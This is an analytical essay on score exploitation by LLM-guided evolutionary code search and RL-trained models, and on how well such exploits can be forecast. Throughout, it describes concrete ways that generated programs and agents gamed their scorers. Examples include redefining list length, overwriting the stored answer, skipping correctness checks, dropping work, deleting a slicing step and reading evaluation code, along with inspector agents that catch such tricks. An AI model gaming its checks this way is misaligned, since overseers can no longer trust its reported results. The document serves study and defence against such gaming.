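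A language model asked for a puzzle about tree traversal will often write a comment saying that the puzzle is about tree traversal, whether or not the code involves it. That habit, together with a labelling model that relies on comments, is enough to produce the whole episode, which Dharna and colleagues instead describe as the writing model lying to reach its objective.

Some exploits are much harder to explain as accidents. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it. Python lets a program define its own type of list and set the number returned as its length, so a scorer that checks the length gets whatever number the candidate program was written to return.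 Honest solutions to a mathematical problem have little use for a list like this.

Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, gave Dharna and colleagues a list of exploits his team had seen, ranging from accidental to elaborate. Some programs returned complex numbers where the scorer was written for real ones, which can happen when a formula takes the square root of a negative number. Some returned vectors with identical entries, which triggered an edge case in the scorer. Others altered their own input or global variables. In the most striking case, a program found where in memory the scorer kept the correct answer and replaced it with one that was easier to match.

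A similar weakness publicly embarrassed the company Sakana AI. In February 2025 it presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana claimed that its kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, but outsiders could not verify the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then acknowledged its system had exploited a memory flaw in the scorer that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

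The case for the intentional stance is strongest for exploits like the false list and the altered answer. Each takes several steps that are useless except for raising the score, so a merely careless programmer would almost never write them. But the proposer is a model trained on enormous amounts of code, and its chance of writing such a program when the prompt doesn't mention scores may be small without being negligible. Nobody has published an estimate of that chance for either exploit. To get one, a team would have to rebuild the prompt that came just before the exploit, remove everything about scores, and sample the model several thousand times. If the false list still turned up at the same rate, the pursuit of a score would have had nothing to do with writing it.

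### Did anyone see them coming?

None of these researchers describe having predicted the exploit before it appeared. Bäuerle and colleagues call such exploits notoriously hard to foresee. Kramár and colleagues found that surprising failures like the crashed server were common. They had learned to expect exploits but not to predict specific ones, and they advise running a small search first to see what goes wrong, then repairing the environment before running a larger one.

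Sakana's case shows that the general forecast can be of little use. By February 2025, researchers had known for decades that evolutionary searches exploit their scorers, even when the mutations are random and no language model is involved. Anyone at the company could have predicted that the loop would exploit a loophole if doing so raised its score. The company's own testing still missed the exploit, and according to the newsletter Import AI (2025), it came to light when a Twitter user examined some of the kernels.

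A list of known exploits would have helped. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common kernel exploits, including a kernel that does nothing. It passes because the scorer reads its output from a region of memory that already holds a correct answer. Someone who knew that pattern could have checked for it in minutes. Novikov's list, which also includes an attack on a stored answer, appeared in print only in 2026. Dharna and colleagues remark that such stories mostly circulate informally among researchers, so a team may well repeat a mistake that another team made years earlier.

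Bäuerle and colleagues used this kind of knowledge in something close to a forecasting test. The AlphaEvolve team had identified many patterns that lead to exploits and wrote them into the prompt of a *critique agent*, a language model that reads the problem description, starting program and scorer before a run begins and warns the user about any weakness it detects. Bäuerle and colleagues found the agent effective at catching common exploits before the search started. New exploits still commonly emerged during the runs, and one mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

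The critique agent may predict familiar exploits well and unfamiliar ones badly, but the study can't establish this. When the agent warned about a weakness, the user would normally repair the scorer, so nobody found out whether the loop would have exploited it. The exploits that did appear were therefore bound to be mostly ones that the agent had missed or the user had failed to fix. Even an agent that predicted exploits very well would leave a record made up mainly of its failures. Bäuerle and colleagues also don't report the number of warnings, false alarms or exploited runs, and they acknowledge that the evidence for their diagnostic tools is limited.

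A proper test would leave some of the flagged scorers unrepaired. For each one, the critique agent would estimate the probability of every exploit on its list of past exploits, and the team would then run the search and grade the forecasts. A second agent should forecast exploits for the same scorers without the list, told only to imagine an agent that wants the highest possible score. If its forecasts were equally accurate, the intentional stance would explain much of the critique agent's success. If they were less accurate, the list would be the useful part, and it contains no claim about what the search wants.

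Some evidence supports the forecast that closing one loophole leads to the use of another. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained by reinforcement learning on the video game StarCraft II. The agents received points for damaging enemy shields, which regenerate, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing off the enemy. After the designers patched this, the agents learned to break the simulator. Training changed the agents themselves, so the parallel with a search loop is loose. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) offers a closer parallel. It describes two structurally different exploits in a single project, and the researchers added a check to the scorer in response to one of them.

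Cloudcast, the task of finding a cheap way to copy data between cloud providers, is a clearer example. In one setting, Cheng and colleagues got candidates that cut the cost by 90 per cent by failing to send some of the data. The scorer in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) checks that each plan covers what it should. But it calculates the price from network data that the candidate submits, so a plan can pass the coverage check and still be priced at a fraction of its true cost.

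Patching the scorer can also end the exploitation. One additional rule seems to have been enough for Cheng and colleagues, whose best load balancer spreads the work as evenly as earlier methods and runs 13 times faster than a frontier laboratory's in-house version. Kramár and colleagues report that changing their metric mitigated the problem with crashed servers. Whether another exploit follows depends on whether the scorer has another loophole that the proposer can find. To judge that, an observer has to read the scorer and know what the proposer can do.

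### Forecasting *whether* and forecasting *which*

A log score shows the difference between predicting that a run will end in an exploit and predicting which kind of exploit it will be. Suppose an observer gives a long run a 90 per cent chance of ending in an exploit, and it does. The observer loses 0.11 nats. Now suppose there are 20 kinds of exploit and the observer has no idea which is most likely. Each gets 4.5 per cent, so the observer loses 3.1 nats when one of them occurs. A second observer who also gave an exploit a 90 per cent chance, but assigned half of that to the kind that occurred, would lose only 0.8 nats. The two observers agree on how likely an exploit is, yet the second scores 2.3 nats better on every such run.

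The intentional observer predicts that the search will exploit whichever loophole adds the most points. This rule works when all the loopholes are about equally easy to find, but it can fail badly when they aren't. Suppose one exploit adds 100 points and the proposer writes it once in a million attempts, while another adds 5 points and appears once in a thousand. In a run of 2,000 independent proposals, the small exploit has an 86 per cent chance of appearing and the large one has a 0.2 per cent chance. The observer would predict the large one and almost always be wrong.

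An observer could reply that the loop would have preferred the larger exploit but didn't know about it. This is consistent with the informed intentional model, provided that the observer ascribes the ignorance before the run. In the published cases, observers usually ascribe both the ignorance and the goal afterwards. We might say before a run that the load-balancing search wants evenly loaded processors, then say afterwards that it wanted an even load no matter what else happened, even if the model was missing 97 per cent of its experts. The scorer gave equal weight to balance and speed, so if the winning program had instead returned a fixed plan almost instantly, we would have said just as confidently that the search wanted speed.

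Kramár and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve sometimes "optimized for crashing inference servers". This accurately summarizes what the winning programs did, but as a statement of a goal it stopped being true once the team changed one line of the metric. "It wants a high score" fits the runs both before and after the change. It would also fit a run that never crashed a server, as long as the observer could add that the search hadn't found that loophole.

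Observers can rule out that escape by deciding in advance what the loop could know. Google Cloud recommends putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see. An intentional observer who takes this into account should predict that exploits relying on details of the scorer's code will become rare, because the loop can no longer learn those details. The mechanistic observer expects much the same, because the details are no longer in the prompt. Both should expect accidental exploits, such as a stray complex number, to continue at about the same rate. An observer who said only that the loop wants a high score, without ascribing any beliefs to it, would have no reason to expect any change.

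### Missing denominators

Most of the evidence in this area consists of anecdotes, which people tell because they are striking. Dharna and colleagues say they set out to collect surprises. Sixteen of their 26 anecdotes were new accounts from the scientists involved, which makes the collection a valuable record of what can happen. It can't show how often it happens, because people rarely report a search that had a loophole available and didn't exploit it.

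One report of an exploit is weak evidence about how often exploits happen. If only one AlphaEvolve experiment in 1,000 ended in an exploit, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of at least one among 2,300 experiments. If half of all experiments did, at least one would be practically certain. So learning that the 2,300 experiments included a false list favours the higher rate over the lower one by a factor of only 1.1.

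Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of one in 1,000. But "frequent" could mean 5 per cent or 50. The rate per experiment might also be very different from the rate per problem. Their mathematicians often launched a short exploratory experiment, spotted an issue, and restarted with a modified version, so one badly written scorer could account for several exploited runs.

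Published cases also understate how often exploits happen, because unnoticed exploits go unreported. Sakana's kernels might have passed for a triumph if outsiders had not tried to verify them. In the Cloudcast case, the most natural check is to run the winning program again, but this reproduces the same false price and would reassure the team. To catch the exploit, the team would have to compare the network that the program submitted with the real one.

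The most informative missing cases are those in which exploiting a loophole would have raised the score but the search didn't exploit it, because they are where the prediction from "it wants a high score" fails. Such cases are hard to notice, and few are on record. In one, ShinkaEvolve returned a circle packing that left most of the permitted slack unused, which came to light only because the researchers checked the result against the exact rules. To find others, someone would have to look for loopholes in the scorers of runs that succeeded without cheating, which is tedious and unlikely to produce a publishable surprise.

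Some studies are beginning to report how many cases they examined as well as how many had problems. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* audits the scorers of five tasks and finds that three of them accept programs that skip most of the work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of attempts at code optimisation, using three frontier models and five agent designs. It uses realistic tests hidden from the agents to detect when a program improved its visible score without getting any better at the real job. This design counts runs without exploits as well as runs with them, and both counts are necessary for comparing forecasts.

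### Treating the loop as an opponent

Engineers could reply that, whatever the statistics, people who imagine the loop as an opponent write better scorers, because they look for weaknesses before the loop can exploit them. Much of the published advice takes this approach. Cheng and colleagues recommend adversarial tests and scorers that combine several signals. Google Cloud suggests scanning each candidate for functions that could interfere with the evaluation, and confirming that the code outside the editable section hasn't changed. It also suggests running the program twice on the same input to check that the answers match, and being suspicious of any program that finishes within microseconds, since it has probably memorised the answer.

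*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) goes further with a system called Vesper. A separate AI agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the scorer and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. The stated reason is entirely mechanistic: one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the archive until further searching is pointless.

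The engineers' reply is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it by having two groups write scorers for the same task and telling only one group to imagine an opponent. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that the intentional forecast is accurate, because a precaution can be worth taking against something unlikely. If closing a loophole takes an hour and an exploited run wastes 50 hours of work, any loophole with more than a 2 per cent chance of being exploited is worth closing. An engineer who is 95 per cent sure that the loop will exploit a loophole and a colleague who puts the chance at 3 per cent should both spend the hour. Their scorers will be equally good, even though one of their forecasts may be badly wrong.

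Imagining an opponent can also lead engineers to block good programs, which the reply doesn't mention. The functions that Google Cloud recommends forbidding include `getattr` and `setattr`, which read and change an object's attributes and are common in legitimate Python programs. Each such ban removes some legitimate candidates along with the exploits, and an inspecting agent like Vesper's will sometimes reject a good program because it looks strange. To decide whether a particular ban is worthwhile, an engineer needs to sample the proposer and estimate how often it would write the exploit and how often it would use the same function legitimately.

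## Why do some runs miss a loophole that others find?

The strongest evidence against "it wants a high score" comes from runs that didn't use a loophole that would have raised their score. Oved and colleagues' experiments contain hundreds of these runs. After noticing that one of their winning programs was cheating, the researchers checked the logs of 600 runs to see how many others were, as described in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*.

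The runs covered five tasks and three search methods, with 40 runs for each combination and 200 proposals in each run. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, made every proposal. The methods were OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve (an adaptive variant) and EvoX, which evolves its selection rule along with the programs. For each run, the team checked whether the best program had completed the whole task. When they couldn't tell from the logs, they ran the program again.

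| Task | What the scorer let through | Runs whose best program did this | Implied chance per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Serving 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | 0.0010 |
| Transaction scheduling | Placing 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | 0.00013 |
| Cloudcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 | 0.00009 |
| Cloudcast | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 | 0.00009 |
| Circle packing | Nothing | 0 of 120 | – |
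| Heilbronn triangle | Nothing | 0 of 120 | – |

Like the earlier calculations, the last column assumes that every proposal has the same chance, *q*, of being an exploit. Cloudcast's total is 113 because seven of its winners would not run again.

Circle packing and the Heilbronn task served as controls because their scorers check the output themselves. The Heilbronn task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On the other three tasks, the loophole was available in every run, but most runs missed it, including 98 of 120 on PRISM and 117 of 120 on transaction scheduling.

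In PRISM, which assigns language models to graphics processors, a program can raise its score by serving fewer requests. The score adds the reciprocal of the peak memory pressure to the share of requests served. Programs that don't use the exploit score about 26.3, and the share of requests contributes at most 1 point. A program that serves only 2 per cent of requests loses 0.98 points, but it scores higher overall if the lighter load improves the rest of its score by 4 per cent. Almost any program that fails on most of its inputs might achieve this, which may be why the PRISM exploit turned up eight times as often per proposal as the one in transaction scheduling.

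### A loophole worth five times the honest score

The goal of the transaction task is to order database transactions so that they delay each other as little as possible. The score is 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the total time to run three workloads of 100 transactions each. The scorer checks that the returned list is a permutation of the indices it contains, but not that it includes all 100. Two AdaEvolve runs scheduled only one transaction per workload, which cut the makespan to 46 and raised the score to 21,277. EvoX's best schedule included every transaction and scored 4,386, with a makespan of 227.

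In the third exploited run, OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and completed all of them in the other two, scoring 4,973. A scheduler with a bug that loses transactions on some inputs would do the same. An agent that had noticed the loophole would have dropped transactions in all three workloads and more than quadrupled the score.

Even the two AdaEvolve programs may not have exploited the loophole fully. An empty list is also a permutation of the indices it contains. If the scorer accepts an empty list, a program that schedules nothing has a makespan of 0 and scores 1,000,000.

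### How much a clean record shows

Three exploited runs in 120 is 2.5 per cent, which puts *q* at about 0.00013, or one exploit in 7,900 proposals. The invented loophole in the earlier calculations had a rate of 0.0001, so that example was realistic. All 40 of EvoX's winners placed every transaction, but this may be due to chance rather than the method, because 40 runs have a 36 per cent chance of containing no exploit at this rate. If we scatter three exploits at random over the 120 runs, at least one of the three methods has no exploited runs 77 per cent of the time.

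The team also repeated the three systems tasks with a different proposer, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, and found no transaction exploit among 118 winners. This is only weak evidence that Gemini is less prone to the exploit. At the gpt-5-mini rate, the chance of 118 clean runs is about 5 per cent, but that calculation treats a rate estimated from three events as exact. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is about 0.5 to 7 per cent, and across that range the chance of 118 clean runs falls from 55 per cent to about 1 in 5,000. It is fairer to compare the two models directly. If three exploits fell at random among all 238 runs, gpt-5-mini would get all three 13 per cent of the time. Gemini also found a different loophole, as three of its Cloudcast winners misreported their price.

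The chance of finding an exploit may also change during a run. AdaEvolve's expected best score on the transaction task stops rising after about 40 proposals, so its exploits came early. If the chance were constant, two exploits would both appear in the first fifth of a run only 4 per cent of the time. Perhaps exploits are more likely early on because the archive still holds few complete schedulers for the proposer to imitate.

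This affects forecasts for longer runs. With a constant *q*, a run of 2,000 proposals has a 22 per cent chance of finding the exploit. If exploits only appear in the first 40 proposals, the chance stays at 2.5 per cent however long the run is. Two exploits are too few to show which forecast is right.

### One discovery, 69 programs

In the worst transaction run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the exploit's score. The proposer almost certainly didn't generate the exploit independently 69 times, since at a rate of one discovery in 7,900 proposals, even a second independent discovery in the same run would be unlikely.

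The first exploit entered the archive with a score about five times that of any honest program, so selection favoured it as a parent. The proposer's edits usually left it still scheduling one transaction, but they changed the text, so the archive counted each result as a new program. Honest schedulers, with scores of about 4,300, had little chance of being selected as parents again. In three runs, the exploit dominated the upper archive so completely that the team left those runs out of its comparison of search methods.

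A forecaster who counted programs instead of runs would overestimate the rate of discovery by a factor of more than 20, because this run alone produced 69 exploits among the task's 24,000 proposals, or 0.3 per cent.

Saying that the search "wants" a high score fits what happened after it discovered the loophole. The search returned to the exploit repeatedly and neglected everything else, as a person might after finding an easy way to win. The selection rule predicts this equally well, though, and the description fits badly before the discovery. In 117 runs, the search spent 200 proposals improving legitimate schedules when leaving out most of the transactions would have given it five times the score.

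### Five deleted characters

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* includes the code of an exploit, so we can ask how the proposer came to write it. The project, CacheCraft, aims to save memory. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token in a *key–value cache*, which it uses while writing its answer. With a long prompt, the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. CacheCraft evolves rules for discarding the stored numbers for most tokens.

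Each candidate contains one function that gives every token an importance score and another that returns a list of the tokens to keep. The scorer runs an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the reduced cache on RULER, a set of tests that mostly require finding information in a long text. When no tokens are discarded, the model scores 95.7 out of 100.

The function that chooses tokens ended with `np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`. The first part rearranges the tokens so that the *k* most important come last, and `[-k:]` takes those last *k*. In two of four runs of 500 proposals, the proposer (a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters) removed the `[-k:]`, so the program kept every token. The scorer never counted how many tokens a candidate had kept, and both runs ended with a score of 95.6.

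The researchers became suspicious because this was almost exactly the score of an uncompressed cache. When they restored the missing slice and made the programs discard 88 per cent of the tokens, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The other two runs never found the exploit. One of them finished with a best score of 28.9, although deleting five characters would have raised it to about 95.6.

A later run of 1,500 proposals went wrong in the same way. By proposal 1,073 it had a legitimate program that scored 90.7, close to the project's best published rule. At proposal 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. This program was also missing `[-k:]`, but this time the change was in code the proposer was not supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the editable part, but OpenEvolve, the software running the search, applied edits anywhere in the file, and its default prompt did not mention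 those comments.

The researchers describe these as two structurally different exploits, but both involve the same deletion. They are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed for the forecast that closing one loophole leads a loop to find another.

Saying that the search "wants" a high score explains why the cheating program replaced the honest one at proposal 1,264, but so does a rule that keeps the highest-scoring program. The form of the exploit looks more like a mistake than a deliberate choice. It computed importance scores and reordered the tokens by importance, then kept every token, which made the scores unnecessary. A few lines earlier, the same function already had code that returned every token when the cache had room. An agent that meant to keep everything could have used that code and skipped the rest.

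Another edit from the 1,500-proposal run reduced a data structure in the locked code from 22 fields to 5, apparently to no benefit. This makes it less convincing to defend the intentional reading by saying that deleting five characters takes the least effort, or that a cunning agent would leave the program looking normal. If a proposer aimlessly edits locked code and breaks things, some of its edits will happen to raise the score, and selection keeps those.

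The logs could provide a better test. During the long run, only about 12 per cent of proposals passed the scorer's checks and entered the archive, and the rejected ones probably include many slips. If the proposer drops slices out of carelessness, it should also drop them where this ruins the program, and about as often. If nearly all the dropped slices are where this raises the score, carelessness can't be the explanation.

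### What the proposer can reach

How often a run finds a loophole also depends on how much of the program the proposer can rewrite. Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the proposer could rewrite the whole file than when it could make only limited edits. They give no counts but describe two cases.

In PRISM, a rewrite deleted the variable that held the processors' memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In Cloudcast, the model was meant to improve only the function that finds a path through the network. A full rewrite also let it change what was sent, which is how candidates achieved the false saving of 90 per cent.

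Two ordinary habits could have produced the PRISM exploit, even though it sounds devious. Models sometimes omit something when they copy a long file. Cheng and colleagues also note that GPT-5, one of the two main models in their experiments, tends to write extensive code for handling edge cases. If the model omits a limit and an error handler happens to surround the place where it is missing, the program runs without the limit.

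Such accidents are much more likely when the model writes more new code. Suppose that each line it writes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing something important. Rewriting a 300-line file then has a 3 per cent chance of doing damage, while a 15-line edit has a 0.15 per cent chance. The intentional observer can also predict a difference, since an agent with more freedom has more ways to cheat. But the desire for a high score is the same whether the model rewrites the file or edits it, so that desire can't explain why exploits are more frequent with rewrites.

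Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits because they leave code outside the marked region unchanged. But CacheCraft's long run used limited edits, and its locked code changed anyway. The protection therefore depends on software that rejects edits outside the region. CacheCraft's researchers estimate that adding this check to OpenEvolve would take about ten lines of code.

Giving the proposer more access can have a much larger effect. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, the proposer was a coding agent packing 26 circles, and it could open files, run evaluations and revise its work before submitting it. With OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex as the agent, Vesper's inspector flagged between 8 and 17 per cent of the programs as exploits. When the researchers turned the inspector off, the best recorded sum of radii was more than 10 billion.

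The same model scored far lower without file access. OpenEvolve only asked gpt-5.2-codex for code, and none of the roughly 1,500 programs in each run scored above 2.55. A cheaper model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, had the same file access as gpt-5.2-codex and produced no flagged exploits. The inspector was also gpt-5.1-codex-mini, so it might have missed exploits that the same model wrote. But with the inspector off, the cheaper model's best scores were 2.63598 and 2.63586, in line with the best legitimate packings. Each condition had only two runs, but a gap between 2.5 and 10 billion is hard to attribute to chance.

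This result supports the intentional stance more than any other in this group of studies. An observer who asked what each proposer had the chance to learn would have predicted more exploits from an agent that could read the evaluation code. Knowing that gpt-5.1-codex-mini was the weaker model would have helped the observer predict that it would find fewer. The observer could have known both facts before the runs began.

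It also conflicts with advice in the CacheCraft paper, which recommends stronger proposers on the grounds that they are more likely to respect a boundary that the software doesn't enforce. Better models should produce fewer exploits if most exploits are slips, but more if exploits come from working out how to raise the score, as happened with gpt-5.2-codex. A forecaster therefore has to judge which kind of exploit is more likely with a particular scorer. A missing check on the length of a list makes slips likely, while evaluation code that an agent can read and modify gives it more opportunity to work out how to raise the score.

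### Did the observer predict the ignorance or read it off the result?

Someone who says the search "wants" a high score can reply that some runs overlook a loophole in the same way that a chess player who wants to win can overlook a forced win.

An observer who attributes ignorance to a run has to do so before it starts. Before their first proposals, the 120 transaction runs had the same task, scorer and language model, so under Dennett's rule they all had the same beliefs about the loophole. An observer who says that three of the runs knew about it and 117 didn't got this from the results.

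The mechanistic account can't identify the three runs in advance either. It assigns each run the same small chance of finding the loophole, because the differences between runs come from random draws. With one exploit in 7,900 proposals, estimating that chance by sampling would take as much compute as dozens of runs.

An observer might do nearly as well without sampling. Suppose the observer reasons that proposers usually overlook loopholes and gives every run a 10 per cent chance of ending in an exploit. Over the 120 transaction runs, this forecast has a total log penalty of 19 nats, compared with 14 for a forecast of 2.5 per cent. On PRISM, its penalty is 61 nats, compared with 57 for a forecast of 18.3 per cent. Over all 240 runs, the rough guess is only 9 nats worse than the other two forecasts, which were fitted to the results. An observer who assumed that a loop that wants points will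 find them, and so forecast 95 per cent each time, would have a penalty of about 645 nats over the same runs.

So "it wants a high score, but it usually overlooks things" can be a fairly accurate forecast. Its accuracy comes almost entirely from the second half. The 10 per cent figure comes from experience of how often search loops cheat, and an observer could use it without assuming that the search wants anything.

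Forecasting which loophole a run will find first requires more detailed knowledge of what the proposer writes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in a related setting, using reinforcement learning to train a small language model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless answers, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 patterns like these, the researchers measured how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two.

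Twelve of the 36 main runs ended up exploiting the judge. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product of two factors, the judge's acceptance rate and the model's own tendency to produce the pattern. Only 6 of the 12 started with the pattern that the judge accepted most often, so an observer who knew the judge's weaknesses and assumed that the model would go for the easiest reward would have been right half the time. The researchers then ran six more tests in which the product pointed to one pattern, while either the judge's acceptance rate or the model's habits alone pointed to another. Their forecasts from the product, recorded before training, correctly predicted the first pattern and roughly when it would take hold in all six tests.

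Reward mattered more later in training. In four of those six tests, the first pattern to take hold was the one the judge accepted less often. In three of those four, the pattern it accepted more often had taken over by the end. Assuming that the model pursues reward was therefore a poor way to predict where exploitation would start, but a much better way to predict where it would finish. A search loop may behave similarly if its archive receives several exploits, since selection will favour the one with the highest score. The transaction runs suggest that many loops won't get that far within 200 proposals.

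As with the StarCraft agents, the comparison with search loops is loose, because training changes the model itself. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the model on examples of them. Without this, the model produced them in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, and the control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. This is a clear case of missed loopholes, since the reward was available throughout but the model hardly ever wrote anything that would earn it.

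In CacheCraft, taking the proposer's ignorance into account would have made an observer's forecast worse. The prompts didn't include the scorer's code, so the proposer had no way to learn that the scorer didn't count tokens. The parent program was carefully written to return exactly as many tokens as the budget allowed. A rational agent in that position would expect the scorer to reject a program that kept everything, and would have little reason to write one. The observer should therefore have predicted that the runs would miss the loophole, but two of the four found it. A proposer can write such a program by mistake, whatever it believes about the scorer, so an observer can only predict the mistake by knowing which ones the proposer tends to make.

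## Why does the loop so often return tricks that are already known?

If we say only that a search loop wants a high score, we should expect it to return the best method available, whether or not it is well known. If we use the mechanistic account, we should instead expect a good method that the proposer often writes, usually because it appears in the training text or the prompt. The two predictions agree when the best method is well known, but differ when it is obscure and an ordinary one scores nearly as well.

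Suppose a textbook optimisation method scores 2.60 on the circle task and appears in one proposal in five, while an obscure method scores 2.63 and appears in one proposal in 20,000. After 200 independent proposals, the loop has a 99 per cent chance of returning the textbook method. If one extra sentence in the prompt makes the obscure method a thousand times more likely, or one proposal in 20, the loop is almost certain to return it instead, although neither method's score has changed.

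Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution on most of their 67 problems. This count does not support one account over the other. The researchers included some of the problems as benchmarks because mathematicians had already solved them, and the best possible result on a solved problem is a rediscovery.

### Known answers that appear at once

One benchmark was the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits how large a function's Fourier transform can be compared with the function itself. The function that reaches the limit is a Gaussian, or bell curve. AlphaEvolve had to write a function that came as close to the limit as possible, and Georgiev and colleagues varied how much the prompt revealed about the problem. With every prompt, it proposed a Gaussian immediately or within two iterations. On a related inequality, where the best function is a power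 of 1/cosh *x*, it found the right form within two iterations.

Two rounds of feedback are too few for selection to have shaped these answers. The researchers conclude that the language model recognised the ratio it had to maximise and recalled the theorem. A conventional optimiser would also have come close to a bell curve, but it would have returned a list of numbers instead of a formula.

The rediscovery of Shortest Makespan First is harder to interpret. This algorithm, published in 2024, was the best available for the online version of the transaction task, in which the scheduler can't revise its earlier choices. It starts with a random transaction, then repeatedly samples a few of those remaining and appends whichever adds least to the total running time. Cheng and colleagues started OpenEvolve from a scheduler that ordered transactions at random, and within 100 iterations it produced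 the same algorithm. They think this probably happened because the proposer, GPT-5, had the original paper in its training data.

That may be right, but the search reached this method less directly than it reached the Gaussian. Some early candidates sorted transactions by length, which has little to do with how much they delay each other, and others grouped them by number of writes. Choosing the best immediate next step is also one of the first ideas taught in algorithms courses, so a proposer with no exposure to the paper could plausibly have arrived at the method gradually.

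In the offline version, the scheduler has the whole batch in advance, and Cheng and colleagues knew of no published solution. OpenEvolve produced a program that cut the total running time by 60 per cent compared with Shortest Makespan First. (A summary in the same paper gives the gain as 34 per cent over a strong baseline.) The result can't come from memory of a finished algorithm, but it can come from memory of the parts, which are all standard techniques. The program works out which order takes less time for every pair of transactions, then ranks the transactions with a Borda count, a method from voting theory. It also builds schedules by greedy insertion and beam search, and improves them by swapping and moving transactions. Whether the loop returned something new depends on whether we look at the whole program or its parts.

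Kramár and colleagues had a similar experience with their probes. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt, so a short harmful passage can get lost in a long text. The team designed an alternative, MultiMax, in which each of the probe's parallel components, or heads, uses only its highest-scoring token. AlphaEvolve started from an ordinary attention probe and produced almost the same design early in its run.

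MultiMax was the team's own invention, so the proposer's training data is unlikely to have included it. But the team notes that taking a maximum over parts of a text is an old technique, and replacing an average with a maximum is a small edit. The change also improved the score, because the metric included errors on long prompts. The researchers and the loop may have converged on a familiar idea that suits the problem.

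In that project, asking for originality seems to have changed the programs' vocabulary more than their methods. One prompt included a request for a crazy idea that "definitely nobody else would think of", and late in the run the best programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The final winner's code combined gating, maximum and minimum pooling, and two kinds of regularisation, all familiar from other neural networks.

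Some results are hard to attribute to recall at any level. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all other pairs, but it couldn't rule out as many as they expected. When they studied its polynomials, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to sum to zero.

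### Known answers that the loop misses

Cases where a loop fails to use a published method are better evidence about the two accounts. In one case, AlphaEvolve searched for difference bases. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} works for *n* = 6. The aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by *n*, as small as possible. In this example it is 16/6, or about 2.67. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 unaided. Georgiev and colleagues then gave it code for Singer difference sets, an established construction, and it reached 2.6390.

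Another example is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, people had found an arrangement of 592 before AlphaEvolve raised the record to 593. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ShinkaEvolve reached only 402 on a budget of $20, and two simpler methods each reached 438. None of the three returned the much larger published arrangement.

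The result often depends on hints. Georgiev and colleagues compared runs with and without them on difference bases, Nikodym sets and the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite version of the plane with *q*² points. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. The Hardy–Littlewood task is to prove a large lower bound on a constant whose exact value is about 1.5675. Cheng and colleagues tested hints on expert balancing and Cloudcast, and *Simple Baselines* tested them on circle packing.

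| Task | Without the hint | Hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases (lower is better) | No better than 2.6571 | Code for Singer sets | 2.6390 |
| Hardy–Littlewood, general formula (higher is better) | 1.5 | Ideas from a published construction | About 1.533 |
| Nikodym sets, points left out | Order of *q* log *q* | Leaving out about *q*^(3/2) is possible | About *q*^(3/2) |
| Expert balancing | Stalled after 12 iterations | Try proportional allocation | 28% better |
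| Cloudcast | Stalled after 8 iterations | Send data along a shared tree | 48% better |
| Circle packing | Best bound in 1 of 3 runs | The record and expert tips | Best bound in 3 of 3 runs |

The hint for expert balancing led the search to Hamilton's method, an eighteenth-century rule for allocating seats in the United States Congress. Suppose a program must divide ten copies among three experts that carry 47, 33 and 20 per cent of the load, so their exact shares are 4.7, 3.3 and 2.0 copies. Each expert first gets the whole-number part of its share, which uses nine copies. The last copy goes to the expert with the largest fraction left over, so the experts end up with 5, 3 and 2 copies.

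Cheng and colleagues present Hamilton's method as an example of a language model borrowing from a distant field. They also report that a hint about proportional allocation guided the model to it after the search had stalled. Hamilton's method is an apportionment rule, designed to allocate things proportionally, so the hint had already supplied much of the connection to that field.

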